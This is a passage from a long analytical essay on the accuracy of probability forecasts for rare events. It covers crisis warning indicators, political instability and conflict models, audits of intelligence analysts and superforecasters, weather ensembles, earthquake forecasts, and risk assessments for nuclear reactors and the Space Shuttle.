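An update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), tested indicators that other researchers had reported as successful against several measures of severity and in several groups of countries. Richer countries seemed to suffer more. Countries with current account surpluses, which broadly means they earned more abroad than they spent there, seemed better protected. Few other indicators were clearly reliable.

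The two studies are strong evidence that no simple checklist would have identified the countries that suffered most in 2008, but weaker evidence against warning models in general, because all 107 countries went through a single event, the same global crisis. The 2009 study also ignored contagion between countries. A country with sound domestic indicators could still suffer if its banks had bought American mortgage debt. A worldwide lending boom cannot explain why one country suffered more than another, though it might have been a good reason to expect trouble somewhere.

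Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, favor lending over other indicators. Their credit gap measures how far the ratio of private debt to GDP has risen above its long-run trend. They reason that banks lend to weaker borrowers late in a boom, and that these borrowers default together when prices fall. International banking rules use the gap to guide when banks should build up extra capital. The same line of research produced the debt service ratio, which removed the false alarm of 2024 from some of the yield-curve models. The arithmetic above still applies to credit indicators. Many lending booms end without a crisis, so a credit alarm is a reason to take cheap precautions rather than a prediction that a crisis will follow.

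The IMF runs an Early Warning Exercise twice a year with the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, and presents the results to senior officials in private. It also runs a separate vulnerability exercise that rates countries' risk of crisis, and it keeps those ratings confidential. Secrecy avoids public warnings that could start a run on a country's banks. But it also prevents outsiders from counting the hits and false alarms, although they can do this for the IMF's growth forecasts.

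### Predicting which governments will fail

Models of political violence have a longer public record. The Political Instability Task Force, a US government project that started in 1995, has actively used forecasting models since about 2005, according to slides from the consultancy Parus Analytics. The slides list the accuracy of its two-year forecasts as roughly 80 percent, measured as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), not as the share of alarms that prove right.

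The Task Force's best-known model, published in 2010, forecasts the onset of civil wars and of "adverse regime changes", which include coups against democracy and the collapse of central authority. It has only four inputs: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighboring countries have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against minorities. Partial democracies split into hostile factions were the most dangerous type of government, with odds of instability more than 30 times those of full autocracies.

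The researchers fitted the model to 117 onsets of instability, each matched with three stable cases from the same region and year, and it classified about 80 percent of each group correctly. But a quarter of these cases were onsets, compared with about 2 percent of actual country-years. For a more realistic test, they ranked every eligible country by risk in each year from 1995 to 2004, using weights estimated only from earlier data, and counted the riskiest fifth as predictions of instability.

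| | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| All others | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model flagged 86 percent of the onsets and falsely flagged 19 percent of the stable cases, rates similar to those of the hypothetical model above. Because the base rate was only 1.7 percent, instability followed just one alarm in 14. The ranking was still very informative, since the risk of instability was about 24 times as high in the top fifth as elsewhere.

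Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. The researchers estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would have an onset within five years. An aid agency could reasonably use such a ranking to plan for the next decade, but an embassy could not reasonably use it to decide whether to evacuate this year.

The test was only partly independent. The researchers had used data up to 2003 to choose the four inputs and the categories of government, so most of the test decade had already influenced the model's design. They later added four onsets that had not been in the original data, and the model had placed three of them in the top fifth. This result is encouraging, but four onsets are far too few to establish how reliable the model is.

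Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) re-examined the model in *The Future is a Moving Target* and found that its predictive power varied a great deal over time, peaked in the same decade the original researchers had used to test it, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, did not fully account for the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a model's good record in one decade is limited evidence that it will do well in the next, even when the record contains enough events to rule out luck.

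### Continuing wars and new ones

Researchers at Uppsala University and elsewhere run ViEWS, a conflict warning system that has published monthly forecasts for Africa since mid-2018. Publishing forecasts in advance makes its record more credible than the usual test of a conflict model. *The role of theory in conflict prediction* (Mittermaier, 2026) explains that researchers usually hold back part of the data, such as the latest year, and check the model against it. But they can look up what happened in that period, and they may try many models until one does well.

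In *ViEWS 2020*, Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first 18 months of forecasts from their own system and found that they performed well compared with its earlier tests on 2015–17. For 2020 to 2022, they forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and saw signs of lower risk in Cameroon and Mozambique. The first three countries were already at war. In Mozambique, insurgents captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia in August 2020. This one case cannot show that the stated probability was wrong, but it does show that a change in conflict is harder to forecast than the continuation of a war.

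Wars tend to last, so a forecast of no change can score very well on a test that mixes old wars with new ones. For example, suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war, and over the next year two of the wars end and one new war starts. A forecast of no change would be right about 97 countries and identify 18 of the 19 at war a year later, or 95 percent, but it would miss the only new war. A conflict model's overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether it can warn of an outbreak, and evaluators need to score countries at peace separately.

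Past violence is an extremely powerful predictor of conflict because countries often get stuck in cycles of violence. But a government that wants to prevent wars needs warnings about countries without recent violence, where the yearly risk is below 1 percent. At that level of risk, even a model that flagged 80 percent of outbreaks and only 20 percent of peaceful years would be right in fewer than one alarm in 25. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh tried to forecast conflict in these countries by using software to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics and feeding the changing mix of topics into a statistical model. In their analysis of how policymakers should use the resulting risk estimates, the best policy when alarms are often wrong or intervention seldom works is to intervene less and only where the forecast risk is highest.

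ViEWS also forecasts where inside a country people will die, and these forecasts, too, rely heavily on the past. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares ViEWS with a rival model called ShapeFinder, examines the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The ViEWS map closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares, but only seven squares had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 predictions were too high. ShapeFinder predicted eight such squares.

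This is one example, chosen by supporters of the rival, and the count may be unfair to ViEWS. A forecast of the average number of deaths can be correct even if it predicts deaths in many squares where none occur. If each of ten squares has a 10 percent chance of an attack that kills 100 people, the correct forecast is 10 deaths in every square, but on average only one square will have any. A density forecast would avoid this confusion by giving the chance of each death toll. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition funded by Germany's foreign ministry, asked researchers to predict conflict deaths and include the uncertainty in their predictions.

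### Tetlock's political experts

Intelligence agencies and foreign ministries rely more on people than on models. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting probability forecasts from political experts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) summarizes his results. The experts did better than undergraduates but much worse than good statistical models. They were overconfident, and more experience did not help. Even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes. According to Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, forecasts more than five years ahead were close to random guesses.

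Tetlock's standard question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. This format suits ordinary changes and produces plenty of data, but it does not separate rare events from ordinary ones. The study is therefore better evidence that experts overestimate their knowledge of politics in general than that they misjudge the risk of war.

### Audits of intelligence forecasts

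Mandel and Barnes found much better results at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials on foreign affairs. From March 2005 to December 2011, the 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division attached numbers to the forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Outside experts checked what had happened, and 1,514 forecasts were clear enough to score.

The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of these forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.074, against 0.240 for always stating the base rate. This is a skill score of 0.69 by the measure used above for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, about twice what the economists achieved for the quarter they were already in. The AUC was 0.94. Senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones.

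The analysts were also well calibrated. Their stated probabilities typically differed from outcomes by about 13 percentage points, mostly because they were underconfident. When they said 75 percent, for example, about 90 percent would have been more accurate. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their judgments to skeptical managers and ministers learn to be cautious. The underconfidence was greater on important and difficult questions, which fits this explanation.

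These results provide little evidence about rare events. Mandel and Barnes do not report how many forecasts concerned such events, but the overall base rate must have been about 40 or 60 percent, because only those values give a base-rate uncertainty of 0.240. The analysts' scale also had no value between 0 and 10 percent, so they could not state a risk of 1 percent. Nearly all the forecasts covered a year or less.

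The base rate has another weakness, which is that it measures how often statements came true, not how often events happened. Analysts could forecast either that a president would win an election or that he would not. An analyst covering 100 peaceful countries might give "war will break out" a 10 percent chance for 50 of them and "war will not break out" a 90 percent chance for the other 50. If no wars follow, the base rate of the statements is 50 percent, the Brier score is 0.01 and resolution is perfect, although the analyst gave every country the same chance of war. Some of the Canadian analysts' high resolution may have come from correctly expecting that dramatic things would not happen. To find out how much, an evaluator would have to rewrite every forecast as the chance of a change.

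Easy questions probably don't fully explain the analysts' results, because the AUC was still 0.91 on forecasts that experts rated as harder. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 of them to numbers. Calibration was again very good, with the same underconfidence, and the results did not support the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

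American audits are less favorable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reviews two of them. Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates and found that the early ones were very overconfident but later ones were better. Of these audits, Miller's comes closest to testing forecasts of rare events, because few countries have ever built nuclear weapons. But for the same reason, many of the judgments must concern the same few countries. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts on various subjects and found poor calibration overall, with overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others.

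Friedman's own study is much larger. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements were true. Statements they put at 90 percent were true 57 percent of the time, and those they put at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.250, and most of them would have done better that way. Ninety-six percent would have improved their scores by making every estimate less certain.

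A two-minute explanation of this bias, given to a randomly chosen group at the start of the survey, lowered the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better). That is a large gain for so little effort, but the group still scored worse than it would have by answering 50 percent to every question.

Friedman's study measured something different from Mandel and Barnes's, which probably explains most of the contrast between their results. The Canadian analysts chose what to forecast within their own specialties, took time over their forecasts and had managers review them. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to questions that someone else had written, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. The 63,130 answers covered only about 250 different questions, so a few misleading questions could have affected the totals.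 Friedman presents the study as a measure of intuition, not of finished intelligence. He argues that intuition still matters in a crisis, when officials have little time to consult analysts, and cites the George W. Bush administration's assumption that Iraq would be easy to stabilize as one example.

### The tournament that identified superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament. Over four years, competing teams gave probabilities for about 500 questions, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year or Tunisia's president would flee within six months. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won clearly. By its own account, as reported by Paal, its best forecasts were 35 to 72 percent more accurate than those of the four other teams. They also beat a prediction market of intelligence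 analysts with access to classified information by about 34 percent.

The project took its most accurate 2 percent of participants, the superforecasters, and put them in teams. They tended to break a question into parts, look up how often similar events had happened, and update their forecasts often as news arrived. Selecting these people improved accuracy more than anything else the project tried, though an hour of training in probability and base rates also helped. But the project did not record how long participants worked, so some of the superforecasters' advantage may have come from effort that a busy analyst could not match.

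Ordinary participants were moderately overconfident. According to Friedman, outcomes they considered 95 percent likely happened closer to 85 percent of the time. Outcomes they had implicitly given a 5 percent chance therefore happened about three times as often as they expected.

The tournament's headline scores combine all the questions, so they do not show how well anyone forecast the rare events. Its questions also tended to cover short periods, in which few rare events happen. Paal describes typical questions as ones that anyone could check within about 100 days. An event with a 2 percent chance in a year has only about a 0.5 percent chance in 100 days. If all 500 questions had concerned events that rare, about three would have happened, too few to compare how well forecasters predicted them.

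Starting in 2017, Norway's defense research institute tested longer-range forecasts in a three-year tournament of 240 questions, which took an average of 521 days to resolve. Paal reports that a group of superforecasters emerged again, without training or teams. Their standardized scores almost equaled those of the American superforecasters' first forecasts (−0.36 and −0.37), and they did better than defense researchers with access to classified information. But a standardized score measures how far someone is ahead of other participants on the same questions. The results are therefore good evidence that the same people stay ahead when forecasting about a year and a half out, but weaker evidence that their long-range forecasts were accurate.

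The favorable results therefore come from questions that were clearly defined and could be answered within a year or two at most. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters also received scores they could learn from, which intelligence agencies rarely provide. Friedman notes that the US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, partly out of concern that it would expose analysts to excessive criticism.

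Methods that work on ordinary questions can do harm when someone applies them to very small risks. The Good Judgment Project improved its combined forecasts by extremizing them, which means moving them toward 0 or 100 percent. This makes sense when several people hold different pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, because together they have reason to be more confident than any one of them. Mandel and Barnes corrected their analysts' underconfidence in a similar way, with the formula

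t = fᵃ / [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ],

where f is the stated probability, t is the corrected one and a = 2.2. This cut the typical calibration gap from 13 points to 4. It changes a forecast of 75 percent to 92 percent, but it also changes a forecast of 2 percent to 0.02 percent, a hundredfold reduction. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record. For a risk of 2 percent or less, that would take hundreds of resolved forecasts of similar events.

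## Weather, earthquakes, reactors and spacecraft

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern air, heat and moisture, and engineers can test a pump or a rocket seal until it breaks. Economists and political analysts have no well-tested theory of what causes recessions and wars. Forecasts of ordinary rain are more reliable than economic and political forecasts, as this difference suggests they should be, but some official estimates of the risk of a major accident have been far too low.

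### Ensemble weather forecasts

A weather model starts from measurements of the present atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The measurements have gaps and errors, and small errors grow quickly, so a single run of the model can easily put a storm in the wrong place. Weather services therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. If 6 of 20 runs produce heavy rain in a town, the raw probability is 30 percent.

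The raw probability is often wrong, because every run uses the same model and shares its faults. Forecasters correct it by checking how often rain followed similar results in the past, and they have plenty of past cases. A service that gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 50 days a year will have 500 such forecasts after ten years. With that many, chance will typically shift the observed frequency of rain by only about two percentage points, or slightly more if rainy days cluster.

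Heavy rain is harder to forecast. In *Radar Maxima*, Hess (2025) evaluated forecasts from the German weather service's 20-run ensemble at 399 stations during 2024. For rain above 5 mm in an hour, the raw forecasts had little skill more than 12 hours ahead. Probabilities above 5 percent were too high, and very low ones were too low. These errors canceled out, so the average forecast almost matched the base rate, and checking only the average would not have revealed them.

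Much of the difficulty comes from location. If a model produces a realistic storm 20 km from where one occurs, the forecast counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Hess instead forecasts the probability that heavy rain will fall on more than 5 percent of the area within 40 km of a station, and corrects the probabilities using data from late 2010 to 2023. These forecasts kept their skill for the full 21 hours tested and were better calibrated, although probabilities above 5 percent were still too high. Some of the improvement comes from predicting an easier event, and Hess could not separate this from the effect of the correction.

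Hess's figures imply that in an average year the 399 stations together have about 13,000 cases of rain above 5 mm an hour on this measure, but only about 93 above 25 mm. The circles overlap, so the 93 cases may represent only about 20 separate storms. Hess therefore limited the statistical evaluation to 5 mm an hour, and good calibration at that level is weak evidence that forecasts of the storms that cause floods are also well calibrated.

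Rain gauges also miss most extreme rainfall. German weather stations record only about 17 percent of hourly rainfalls above 25 mm, and Finley's observers probably missed tornadoes in a similar way. Radar detects most of the rainfalls that the stations miss.

On June 27, 2024, radar showed up to 92.3 mm of rain in an hour in parts of Germany. The ensemble's average forecast, made four hours earlier, peaked at 18.2 mm. The highest values across the ensemble's runs reached 131 mm, but they showed heavy rain in many places that stayed dry. Hess's corrected forecast predicted heavy rain in far fewer places, but it completely missed the most intense rain, on the north coast, because none of the ensemble's runs had indicated it.

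Forecasters who tried the new product in 2023 and 2024 found it useful in some situations but complained that it lowered the probabilities too much. Hess thinks the complaint partly reflects the forecaster's dilemma, because the forecasters were concentrating on severe storms. In some cases the uncorrected forecast had given a 100 percent chance of heavy rain, but none fell.

### Three kinds of earthquake forecast

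An earthquake hazard map shows how strongly the ground at each place is likely to shake over several decades, and engineers use it to set building standards. An aftershock forecast gives the chance of further earthquakes over the next days or weeks. A prediction would specify the time, place and size of a single earthquake, but nobody has found a reliable way to make one.

Aftershock forecasts work because earthquakes cluster. In one common type of model, each earthquake can trigger others nearby, at a rate that declines over time. Italy's geophysics institute regularly gives the government such forecasts, according to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021).

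The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, tests short-term and long-term forecasts prospectively. Researchers submit their models first, and the project compares the forecasts with later earthquakes in regions chosen beforehand. This prevents researchers from adjusting a model until it fits earthquakes they already know about.

*Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012) describes the tests of earthquake forecasts in California. The one-day models divide the state into squares a tenth of a degree wide and forecast earthquakes in each square from magnitude 3.95 upward, in steps of 0.1. One test checks whether the total number of earthquakes fits the forecast, and another checks how probable the observed pattern was under the model. The five-year models are evaluated only on earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.95.

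Most of the earthquakes used to test forecasting models do little damage. As a rule, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so a region has about 100 of magnitude 5 or more for each one of magnitude 7 or more. A test with 30 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more would on average include only 0.3 of magnitude 7 or more. Such a test can show that a model puts moderate earthquakes in the right places, but the model's forecasts of destructive ones still depend on the tenfold rule.

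The Italian test began on August 1, 2009, with eighteen forecasts covering five or ten years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) checked twelve of them against past earthquakes while new ones were still being recorded, and discussed the trade-off between quick and robust results.

Earthquake hazard maps are much harder to test. A typical map shows the level of shaking that each place has a 10 percent chance of exceeding in 50 years, which is an annual chance of about 0.21 percent, or once in 475 years. Critics point to disasters in places that the maps had rated as relatively safe, such as the 2011 earthquake off northeastern Japan. Defenders reply that even if a map is correct, shaking should exceed the mapped level at about a tenth of places within 50 years, and that critics pick their examples after the disaster.

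The defenders are right that a few surprises do not refute a map, but the same argument makes any map very hard to refute. A single earthquake shakes hundreds of neighboring places, so a national record of 50 years might provide only as much evidence as 20 independent sites. Even with a correct map, there would be a 12 percent chance that none of the 20 exceeded their mapped shaking level. Scientists also revise the maps every few years, so no version stays in use long enough for a full test.

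In 2009, officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila did a poor job of explaining a small but raised probability of a large earthquake. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents by predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. A senior civil protection official told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, but an appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

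Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake in a given week is normally 1 in 50,000, and a series of small shocks raises it to 1 in 500. A large earthquake that week is still very unlikely, even though the danger is 100 times as high as usual. Evacuating the city would be a false alarm 499 times out of 500. Less disruptive precautions, such as staying out of the weakest buildings, might still be worthwhile. Telling residents that there was no danger gave them no reason to consider such precautions.

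### How a fault tree works

Engineers often have to estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. By 1975, commercial reactors of the main American types had operated for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, this record could exclude only an annual risk above about 1 in 70 per reactor.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) calculated the risk of reactor accidents, which an earlier government estimate had based on a poll of experts. The study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, took 60 people three years. It put the chance of an accident that killed 3,300 people at about one in a billion. The earlier estimate had put the chance of an accident that could kill 3,400 people a thousand times higher, at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor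 Safety Study*. No operating record could show which estimate was closer.

The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts, operator mistakes and maintenance errors that could cause it. Engineers have failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves because these fail fairly often. They multiply the probabilities along each accident path, then add the results. The general method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

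Imagine a reactor that loses outside power once every ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a year is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

The generators may share a fuel supply, a maintenance crew or a design fault. If 5 percent of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables all the generators at once, the annual risk becomes 0.1 × (0.0005 + 0.0095²), or about 1 in 17,000. The table also shows the effect of adding a third generator.

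| Assumption about failures | Risk with two generators | Risk with three generators |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 5 percent have a shared cause | about 1 in 17,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |

The third generator makes the plant 100 times safer if the failures are independent, but lowers the risk by only about 15 percent with the shared cause.

The event that starts an accident may also disable the equipment meant to control it. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami flooded the backup generators. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that the standard calculation cannot account for this kind of dependence and therefore underestimates the risk. Analysts do include some shared causes of failure, but according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological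 systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012), they usually treat a plant as a closed system and neglect failures that spread.

Analysts can also leave out a path to failure, which can only make their estimate of the total risk too low, because the total is a sum of positive numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, complained that risk assessments assumed that aging caused no damage, that reactor vessels could not fail, and that workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

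An assessment can still overestimate the overall risk if its failure rates are too pessimistic. Only the record of accidents can show whether the errors cancel out.

### Reactor accidents since 1975

The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared this estimate with experience. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years, with three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

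Three accidents are very few. At the predicted rate, the expected number would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent. The 95 percent range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, so it just includes the study's estimate. (This treats Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, as a single accident, because they had the same cause.)

The comparison is also slightly unfair because the study covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Without Chernobyl there are two accidents. Even if all 15,080 reactor-years had come from the designs in the study, the chance of two or more accidents under the study's estimate would be 17 percent. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low but does not prove it.

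The causes of the accidents undermine the study more than their number does. The study concluded that it had probably not overlooked any accident important enough to change the overall risk. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Three Mile Island progressed to a core melt mainly because operators lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had left out of the relevant calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that risk analyses at the time did not cover. Only Fukushima resulted from a type of risk that analysts already recognized.

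Benjamin and colleagues also argue that the true risk in the 1970s may have been ten times the estimate, because two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years. But choosing a period that includes both early accidents and leaves out the quieter years afterwards exaggerates the rate, so the fourfold figure is more reliable.

An official review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis had criticized the study before any of these accidents. According to an NRC summary, the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but found that the study had greatly understated their error bounds. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said that his group had commended the method. The study had estimated that its accident probabilities were uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. The observed rate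 of core melts, based on only three accidents, is just within that range.

Industry researchers thought the study was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that its results were most likely too high by a factor of 12, and *WASH-1400* (1981) argued from operating experience that the study's core-melt probability could not be too low. If the true risk of a core melt had been 12 times lower, or 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year, the chance of even two accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would have been about 0.2 percent, so the later record is strong evidence against this view. But the first report also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study was overconfident.

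Later estimates for individual plants mostly range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. Sornette and colleagues found that even the highest of these implied only about one core-damage event in the history of nuclear power, and about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity. They counted three to five core-damage events and two to four large releases, depending on how they treated Fukushima, but warned that conclusions from such small numbers are unreliable.

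To get more data, they used a list of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The chance of a loss of at least S was proportional to

1/S^0.7,

so losses ten times as large were only about five times as rare. Accidents costing more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the assessments implied. Some of this gap may come from comparing different costs. The list includes lost production and several kinds of nuclear facility, while the *Reactor Safety Study* excluded damage to the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity.

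Sornette and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an accident breaks through one safety barrier after another and the damage multiplies each time. For example, if each barrier has a 20 percent chance of failing and each failure multiplies the damage by ten, then losses ten times as large are one-fifth as common, as in the data. The frequency of incidents fell by roughly 70 percent after Chernobyl, but the proportion that became very costly did not change detectably. Plants apparently became better at preventing incidents but not at stopping them from getting worse.

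*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that safety assessments greatly underestimate accident risk. These studies draw on many of the same accidents, so they are only partly independent evidence.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman found a much larger disagreement at NASA when he served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

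NASA lost Challenger on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22 percent if the engineers were right and 0.025 percent if the managers were, so the accident was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. At the managers' rate, the chance of two losses would have been about 1 in 20,000 even over 1,000 flights, far more than the fleet ever made. A short record can therefore be enough to refute a very low estimate, though it could not have shown whether the true risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 100.

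The managers had evidence against their figure before the accident. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and each Shuttle used two such rockets. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, that great care might reduce it to below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials rejected the comparison with earlier rockets on the grounds that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They seem to have assumed that the Shuttle was as reliable as a crewed spacecraft needed to be.

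NASA also treated successful flights as stronger evidence than they were. The 24 flights before Challenger ruled out only a per-flight risk above about 12 percent. On some of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the rocket joints. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had burned through only a third of the thickness needed for a ring to fail. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

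Benjamin and colleagues list other estimates of the risk of losing a crew:

| Date | Method | Estimated risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of past data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | First limited NASA risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–10 | Full assessments after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

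The 1983 estimate used past failures and predated both accidents, but its warning did not change the managers' view. NASA changed the Shuttle over time, so the numbers in the table are not all estimates of the same risk.

NASA analysts later used the full model, with everything they had learned from both accidents, to estimate the risk of earlier flights. They put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12. They estimated that the risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found with the knowledge available then. These estimates benefit from hindsight and may be too high. If the early risk was about 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was only about 12 percent.

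Before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle. They greatly underestimated how likely these failures were to destroy it, partly because earlier flights had survived. Listing every danger is therefore not enough if the estimated probabilities are wrong.

### Using risk assessments to find weaknesses

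Defenders of risk assessment reply that its main purpose is to show engineers which weaknesses to fix first. If one accident path contributes half the calculated risk and another a thousandth, engineers can sensibly start with the larger one even when the total is wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* draws this lesson from the Shuttle and recommends using risk assessment more to set priorities. An NRC history describes fault trees as good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses, but adds that their probabilities were realistic only when analysts had enough data and imagination. The NRC now combines risk estimates with engineering judgment when it regulates reactors.

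This is a good defense of the method but not of the totals, and it has limits. An assessment cannot rank a path that its authors left out. Missing a shared cause can also change the order of priorities. In the generator example, an analyst who assumed independence would recommend a third generator, even though removing the shared cause would reduce the risk far more.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle became hardly any safer over its first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed the main sources of risk. Large improvements came only after events such as the two accidents. The paper recommends a comprehensive assessment early in a new program so that engineers can find the main dangers without waiting for a disaster. The Shuttle's history supports this recommendation, but it cannot show that an early assessment would have ranked the O-rings and the foam highly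 enough.

Benjamin and colleagues propose a safety margin for the risks that an assessment misses. If experience with similar systems suggests that the real risk is about four times the calculated one, a system with a risk limit of 1 in 100 would need a calculated risk of 1 in 400 or less. NASA's safety advisory panel also warned in 2014 that the early flights of its new rocket and crew capsule could be much riskier than calculated.

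### Conditions for reliable probabilities

Forecasters in these fields do best when they often find out whether their forecasts were right, have a tested causal model, and study a system that changes little. The table compares the fields on these conditions.

| Forecast | Results to learn from | Model of causes | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rain | Daily, at hundreds of stations | Physics, tested every day | High, apart from climate change and new weather models |
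| Aftershocks | Many small ones, few destructive ones | Well-known statistical patterns | High |
| Long-run earthquake hazard | Very few in a human lifetime | Incomplete knowledge of faults | High |
| Core melt | Three accidents by 2012 | Well-tested parts, less certain interactions | Designs and procedures change |
| Shuttle loss | Two accidents | Well-tested parts, less certain interactions | NASA changed it repeatedly |

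Forecasters need results from the kind of event they are forecasting. Thousands of cases of moderate rain are little help in forecasting a storm that hits a station once in 30 years. Even frequent results are not enough without a signal to learn from. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have had feedback every quarter since 1968, but their probabilities for a year ahead remained no better than the base rate.

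A tested model can make up for some of the missing results, because it breaks a rare accident down into failures that happen often enough to count. The model is only as good as the analysts' understanding of how those failures combine. Testing each part separately would not have revealed that foam from the fuel tank could punch a hole in Columbia's wing.

Old results remain useful only as long as the system that produced them is stable. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive. More foam then began to hit the Shuttle, and the later analysis found that the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80 percent. This made the earlier flights a misleading guide to the new risk. Weather services face a milder version of this problem when they introduce a new model. Hess notes that it is still unclear how much data the model must produce before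 forecasters can recalibrate its probabilities.

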